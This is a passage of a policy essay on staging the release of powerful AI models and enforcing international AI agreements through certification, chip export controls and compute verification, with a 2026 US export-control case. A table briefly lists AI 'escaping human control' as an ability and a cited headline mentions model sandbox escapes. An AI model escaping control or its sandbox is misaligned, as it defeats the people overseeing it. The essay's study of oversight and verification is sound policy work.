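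Fixing the flaws was much slower. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code were much faster, fixing over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a less capable public model.

Restricted access therefore has to last long enough for maintainers to work through a queue. If there are *N* serious flaws and they can fix *m* a month, the head start *h*, in months, has to satisfy

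$$\frac{N}{m} < h$$

even before allowing time for users to install the fixes. With 3,900 flaws and a head start of six to twelve months, maintainers would have to fix between 325 and 650 a month. They could reduce the danger faster by starting with the flaws that are easiest to exploit in the most widely used software.

Maintainers seem to have fixed few of the findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings of all severities that Anthropic had reported by early November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes.

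The true number of fixes is probably higher, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest here. Some findings also need no fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust "fishy" numbers based on data it would not release (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic withheld the details because they would help attackers before users had updated. That reason weakens as the flaws get older, since the industry's convention is to publish after 90 days.

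To make early access effective, a regulator would have to fund software repairs as well as arrange access to the model. It could pay maintainers of important open-source software, require vendors to fix serious flaws by a deadline, and require hospitals and power companies to install the fixes. AI can help write the fixes, but someone still has to check that each one works and doesn't break anything else.

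The last step is wider release, and in June Anthropic wanted much stronger safeguards before taking it. From 1 July it offered Fable 5 to everyone, with new protections against bypassing its safeguards, and kept Mythos 5 for approved organisations (ICTbusiness, *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*). In November it released Mythos 5.2, which it says is better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). The queue of flaws that maintainers have yet to fix may therefore grow with each new model, and a rule that required them to clear it before a full release might never allow one.

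The forum post *Proposal* suggests a more practical test. An agreed group of organisations would get each new model two or three months early and report publicly on whether they thought it was safe. The post expects reports of new flaws to become rare eventually. A commenter objects that labs would choose established organisations, which would gain still more power, and that skilled attackers would work harder to pass the vetting than busy defenders would. Public criteria would partly answer the first objection. For instance, anyone who maintains widely used software could qualify, wherever they live. The second objection is harder to answer, although a lab can at least monitor how people use a model on its own servers.

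### Which abilities suit which strategy

| Ability | Value of denying access | Value of adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software that updates quickly | High for a few months, while defenders work | High, if someone pays for the fixes |
| Attacking old equipment in hospitals or power stations | High for longer, because updates are slow or impossible | Moderate: disconnect equipment from the internet and keep backups |
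| Helping someone make a biological weapon | Very high, since one success could be catastrophic | High but slow, apart from screening DNA orders |
| Producing fraud and fake media | Low, because the tools are already widespread | High: identity checks, labels and public awareness |
| Automating AI research, or escaping human control | High while it takes a leading lab's compute | Uncertain, because society has no experience with it |

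A regulator can decide how long to deny access to an ability by comparing the time needed to build a defence, *p*, with the time the ability would take to spread anyway, *w*. If *p* is longer, denial has to cover the difference, *p* − *w*. Suppose *w* is six months. A browser company that can repair its software in two months needs no extra time. A hospital system that takes two years to replace its old equipment needs an extra 18 months. If vaccine factories and stockpiles take three years to build, they need an extra 30 months.

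Those preparation times are only illustrative, but they are a reason to start the slowest defences first, before anyone knows exactly when they will be needed. The buffer for known pathogens may already be well under way. Toner thought it had begun by early 2025, when OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. Screening of DNA orders could be in place sooner than new vaccine factories and would protect people in the meantime. A government would also need the cooperation of every country with a capable developer to delay open release for another 30 months.

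## How international rules could be enforced

Countries that agree to hold back a dangerous model need a way to find out who is cheating and a way to make cheating expensive. Different bodies can do these two jobs. Nuclear inspectors, for example, look for violations and leave the penalties to governments. As with a fine on a lab, the chance of being caught, *q*, and the penalty, *F*, together have to outweigh the gain from cheating, *G*:

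$$qF > G$$

### Certifying countries

A detailed plan for the penalty comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They call it jurisdictional certification because an International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies. It would work like this:

1. The organization and national regulators agree on minimum standards.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law. In one version, it would require licences for models that take more than 10^24 FLOP to train, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
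3. The organization audits each country to see whether its laws meet the standards and whether its regulator can enforce them.
4. Countries that pass receive certification.
5. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries.
6. Members may also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

National regulators would still inspect the companies, so foreign officials would learn fewer of a leading lab's secrets. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the organization to monitor its companies, but would impose any penalties itself.

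Trager and colleagues also suggest requiring members to apply the trade restrictions in order to keep their own certification. Otherwise, each member would prefer to go on trading with an offender and let the others bear the cost of punishing it.

The plan borrows from three industries in which an international body audits countries and national governments act on the results.

| Industry | Who audits countries | What a country that fails may face | What the enforcer has to identify |
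|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | International Civil Aviation Organization | The US can ban its airlines; China and the EU have related rules | The airline's home country |
| Shipping | International Maritime Organization | Foreign ports can detain its ships or refuse them entry | The country where the ship is registered |
| Finance | Financial Action Task Force | A place on a black or grey list | The country a payment comes from |
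| AI, as proposed | International AI Organization | Loss of export markets, and perhaps of chips | The model that helped make a product |

Leaving the penalties to national governments can make enforcement fast. In 2015, after a Russian airliner crashed on a flight from Sharm el-Sheikh, Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian airport without waiting for an international vote.

The last column of the table shows where rules are harder to enforce for AI. An airport official can see which airline a plane belongs to, but a customs officer can't tell by looking at a car which AI model helped design it. The manufacturer could download an uncertified model and use it secretly on its own computers. An import ban would therefore work best against AI services that companies sell openly. For other products, customs officers would have to rely on declarations and audits. Trager and colleagues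 acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid it by moving a project into its armed forces. The major powers agree less about AI than about aviation. Each may suspect that rivals want to use the audits to learn how its best models work.

How much a country loses by staying out depends on how much of its trade is with members. For example, a country that sells $40 billion a year of products containing its AI, and would save $10 billion by ignoring the standards, gains from certification only if members buy more than a quarter of those products. If the United States buys 25% and other members buy 20%, the country has reason to join. But if the United States leaves, the remaining members buy only 20%, and the country gains by leaving too. Its departure makes membership less valuable to everyone else.

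Trager and colleagues warn that a few large markets could set off such a cascade, but they still think a small group might have to start the scheme and recruit others later. To support using trade, they cite research showing that treaties enforced through trade or financial measures are the most likely to achieve their aims. This evidence is encouraging, but governments may accept trade penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

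### The Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge relies more on export controls. He proposes an international agency and a treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, which would stop members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant.

Belfield would build up to this in four phases:

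- **Registry.** Each advanced chip gets a unique identifier, and companies report every transfer. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start.
- **Chain of custody.** A paper trail shows who is responsible for each chip. If one goes missing, the last recorded holder has to answer for it. Auditors check suppliers at random.
- **Chip features.** New chips can confirm where they are, limit how many others they connect to, or stop working unless an outside party keeps renewing its approval.
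- **Denial.** Countries outside the agency's rules can no longer import large numbers of these chips.

The agreement needs few founding members because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the chip supply chain. Belfield also argues that countries cannot usefully stockpile chips because each generation is soon out of date.

That is true for a country that wants to stay at the frontier, but old chips keep working. At 40% of full speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in three months, which is three times California's threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the same chips can train models next year that would need 300,000 chips today. A chip embargo can therefore keep a country behind the leaders, but it is much less effective at stopping the country from gaining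 an ability it has almost reached.

Belfield says countries could evade the agreement through smuggling, domestically made chips and better algorithms, and expects some to resent it as unfair. He argues that it would at least let China regain access to advanced chips if others could verify its compliance. China might still refuse to depend on hardware that foreigners can switch off. Belfield mentions a less one-sided design in which a large training run starts only after several parties approve it. This would stop one country from controlling the switch, but it would also let any party block a run for political reasons.

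### What inspectors could check

Belfield's agency would have to know who was complying before members could withhold chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND and others, divide this job into four questions:

- Did the declared computing really produce the models and outputs that their owner reports?
- Do those models, their data and their code follow the rules?
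- Can the owners of known data centres account for everything their chips did?
- Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips scattered over many places?

A country that wants to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose three independent methods each detect half of the violations in known data centres. Together they detect 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If only two independent methods work on hidden data centres, and each detects 30% of violations, together they detect 1 − 0.7², or 51%. The country would therefore build a hidden data centre. Adding a fourth method at known sites would not help inspectors find hidden ones, so the money should be spent on finding those instead.

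Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that monitor the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle be used to answer all four questions, so one could make up for another's failure.

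**Chip location.** Inspectors can estimate how far away a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals travel at most 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. The check could reveal that someone had moved a chip from Europe to China, but might miss a move across a nearby border. It also fails if someone copies the chip's secret key and answers from another machine.

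Inspectors can estimate how much computing a large data centre does from the electricity it uses. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cautions that rough measurements may reveal only large violations. If the estimate for a centre with 100,000 H100s is off by 10%, the owner could hide the work of 10,000 chips. Those chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in three months, three times the EU's threshold.

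A developer can save copies of its model at regular intervals during training. Inspectors then pick some intervals at random, repeat the calculations on computers they trust, and compare the results. If 5% of the intervals are falsely recorded, checking 60 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95^60). But a truthful record of one training run does not rule out a secret second run on the same chips, so inspectors would also need to estimate the data centre's total computing, for instance from its power use. Detecting data designed to pass these checks is still an open problem.

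In **hardware attestation**, a chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a record of the software it ran. This would show more than a power meter does, but China would have to trust a chip that an American company designed, and many existing chips might need replacing. Alternatively, a device that both sides have examined could monitor the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work. Some versions could be added to existing data centres.

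Inspectors can also use whistleblowers and interviews. Wasil and colleagues point to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported Merrill Lynch for misusing customers' money received $83 million. A government running a secret project could stop its staff from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews in person. Even interviews may fail if the team is small and loyal.

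The table combines the assessments of Baker and colleagues and Wasil and colleagues.

| Check | What it can show | State of the method | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | A large undeclared data centre | In use for nuclear sites | Build underground and release the heat into water |
| Customs and bank records | Unusual purchases of chips | In use against arms trafficking and money laundering | Shell companies; home-made or older chips |
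| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of breach | Largely ready | A small, loyal team |
| Visits to data centres | Whether the chips match the declared stock | Familiar from arms control, but needs the host's consent | Hide the extra hardware |
| Power measurement | Roughly how much computing took place | Turning readings into FLOP needs more research | Stay within the margin of error |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the declared run took place | In development | Forge the data |
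| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | In development, with early commercial use in 2026 | Copy the chip's key or alter its hardware |
| Attestation and traffic monitoring | What the chips ran | In development | Tamper with the hardware |

An agreement could start with existing verification methods, which are best at finding large facilities. Methods for showing what chips are doing were not ready in 2025, and Baker and colleagues thought determined states could probably evade them until researchers made substantial progress. They also warned that verification can expose trade secrets and concentrate power, and recommended that several parties approve any enforcement action.

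Even perfect verification shows only that a country is following the agreed rules. It might prove that a model had passed every required test, but not that the tests would detect a dangerous model.

### Training that inspectors would miss

Baker and colleagues deliberately limit their plan to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. This leaves universities and small companies alone, but training some capable models already takes little more than that. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about what 1,900 H100s can do in three months at 40% of full speed. If compute needs fall threefold in a year, about 620 chips could then train a comparable model in the same time. That is well below the 1,000-chip limit that Trager and colleagues give as an example for licensing data centres.

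A developer could also divide a larger project among several sites. If it split 1,900 chips among three sites, each would have about 630 and stay below the limit. Trager and colleagues suggest considering how chips are connected as well as how many a site has, and requiring data centres to report customers who train frontier models. These reports could show that one customer was using several providers, unless the customer used different companies to hide its identity. Baker and colleagues would count all the chips one owner controls together, but inspectors would first have to find them.

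Inspectors looking for large data centres would probably miss a criminal group running a stolen or downloaded model on a few dozen chips. Attestation and traffic monitoring might eventually detect such use, but only on chips equipped for them. Baker and colleagues admit that a frontier model may be dangerous even when used on a small scale.

A regime based on chips therefore has the best chance of enforcing rules on the newest and largest training runs.

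### The order against Fable 5

In 2026 the United States tried its own penalty with almost no verification system. President Trump's executive order of 2 June invited developers to submit models for voluntary testing and ruled out a mandatory licence. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to impose a mandatory licence on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (News Anyway, 2026), citing a CSIS analysis, reports that the directive required a licence from the department for foreign nationals anywhere in the world to use the models.

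Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationalities. The directive did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they needed nationality checks.

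On 26 June the US government agreed to let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Indian Express's *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which says Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards and releases for these and "future models".

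Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that voluntary testing had become involuntary licensing. He wrote that not even the administration knew what a lab had to do to get approval. Ball had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and was about to join OpenAI. OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

Ball was partly right. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. If a company needs approval under unpublished criteria, unwritten licensing is a fair description. However, the legal power came from export controls, not from the executive order, which does not create a licence. Ball also expected the government to refuse every general release until it had a safety standard,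 but Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

Unwritten rules also weaken the deterrent. Suppose the government penalises reckless labs with probability *q* and careful ones, by mistake, with probability *e*. A lab that becomes careful lowers its chance of a penalty only from *q* to *e*, so the incentive to be careful is

$$(q - e)F$$

If the penalty is $10 billion and the chance of receiving it is 60% for a careless lab and 50% for a careful one, being careful saves a lab only $1 billion on average. If clear rules cut the chance of mistakenly penalizing a careful lab to 10%, being careful would save $5 billion. Anthropic asked for a transparent legal process "grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The company benefits from predictable rules, but they would also help a government that wants labs to be careful.

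The order shows that a government can make a domestic company withdraw a model within hours. It provides much less evidence about enforcing an international agreement, because the government did not have to find a hidden data centre or persuade another country to cooperate.

### Allegations about diverted chips

Chip controls are a better test because the chips leave the country and the buyer may lie about their destination. In November 2026, a case involving Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, increased support in Congress for tighter controls. Coverage of the case mixed up several claims, which the table separates using the account by Lau and colleagues.

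| Claim | Evidence | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The US approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers | Government licensing records | Documented, but none had shipped by May |
| Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in other countries | The Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address this | An acknowledged loophole |
| Megaspeed helped supply restricted chips to China | Press reports and a government investigation | Allegation; Commerce put the company on its export blacklist |
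| A former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset | A *New York Times* report on the conclusions of US intelligence officials | Not established in public |
| Contact from Nvidia's lawyers ended a Commerce investigation of Megaspeed | The *Times* reported that the case went to the Justice Department after the contact | Cause not established; Commerce says it followed proper procedure |

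The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies from Southeast Asia to its blacklist, the Entity List, on 23 November. The list restricts what American companies may export to the companies on it. Officials decide which companies to list, and a listing does not mean that a court has found a company smuggled chips.

Better tracking would not have stopped the approved sales, because they were legal. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. An agreement to withhold chips from certain countries works only if its members want to withhold them, and the American government chose to allow these sales.

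A scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive added to pressure on Congress to include chip controls in the annual defence bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act, one proposal that Lau and colleagues describe, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify the location of their chips.

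Verifying the location of chips helps detect smuggling, but it doesn't show who is renting them. If a Chinese company trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia, the chips are still where their owner says they are. To find out who is using them, a regulator would need reliable records of the cloud provider's customers, including who owns any shell companies among them.

### Acting without China or the United States

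A coalition without China could still control the supply of advanced chips. Belfield thinks an agency made up of the United States and its allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of mutual hostility, Chinese objections to export controls and fear of espionage. The members could inspect one another, but they would have to monitor China through satellites, trade records and intelligence. They could refuse to buy Chinese AI services but could not easily stop people from downloading Chinese open-weight models.

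Some of these governments already cooperate through the San Francisco Declaration, a pact to protect AI supply chains from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*. (Asianet Newsable counted nine partners rather than eight.) The pact could make it easier for members to track chips together, but it does not require them to apply safety standards to their own labs. Unless they do, a certification scheme would be little more than an export control on rivals.

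A coalition without the United States would have some influence over labs and chips, but less than one that included it. Most of the countries behind the Call for Control buy American AI, and the Netherlands, which joined soon after the launch, is home to ASML. ASML makes the lithography machines that manufacturers need for the newest chips. But withholding the machines would hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, and the United States would probably retaliate.

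It is more realistic for countries to make access to their markets conditional on following the rules. The EU can already fine foreign developers that break its rules, and other countries could require the same tests before a model goes on sale. Such rules would cover the models that American labs sell abroad, but not the ones they use only internally.

A lab could also withdraw from those markets, or the US government could order it to. The June directive showed how quickly foreign users can lose access. A country with no good alternative to American models would find it hard to enforce a ban for long, but one that can switch to a comparable open-weight model has more bargaining power. The spread of capable models therefore strengthens smaller countries' position against the leading labs, even though it makes the models harder to control.

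A coalition that did not include both the United States and China could still train inspectors, develop shared tests and set conditions for its own markets. But it could not verify a limit on the largest training runs, because most of them take place in those two countries. Their planned incident channel would not make this verification possible, since it gives neither side a right to inspect the other.

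### How to test enforcement

When inspectors report no violations, there may have been none, or the inspectors may have missed them. A coalition could test whether its inspectors would catch violations by staging some. It would give a team a few thousand chips and three months to hide a training run, without telling the inspectors where to look. Baker and colleagues and Wasil and colleagues both recommend exercises in which experts try to defeat verification methods.

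If inspectors found 18 of 20 staged violations, the best estimate of *q*, the chance of detecting a violation, would be 90%. Even if they found all 20, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). They should also visit sites that are following the rules, to measure how often they raise false alarms. Real violators may be more inventive than the test team, so the tests would probably overstate how well the system detects violations.

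Auditors could test a chip registry with random checks. If they picked 300 registered chips and found every one where it should be, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were missing. This works only if owners don't know in advance which chips the auditors will pick.

The penalty needs to be tested separately from detection, because governments may detect a breach and do nothing. The strongest evidence that they would act would be a coalition suspending the certification of a rich or friendly member, and the other members then restricting trade with it even though this hurt their own economies. Suspending a small country with little trade would be much weaker evidence. The penalty would have worked if the offender changed its practices to regain certification.

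Governments should also measure the time between a suspicion and a penalty. Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed when the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025, and the blacklisting followed about a year later. Investigators need time to establish the facts, and a premature penalty could punish an innocent company. But if compute needs fall threefold in a year, a diverted chip can do the work of three by the time the penalty arrives. An agreement could let members suspend new shipments during an investigation, with a deadline for making the case or lifting the suspension.
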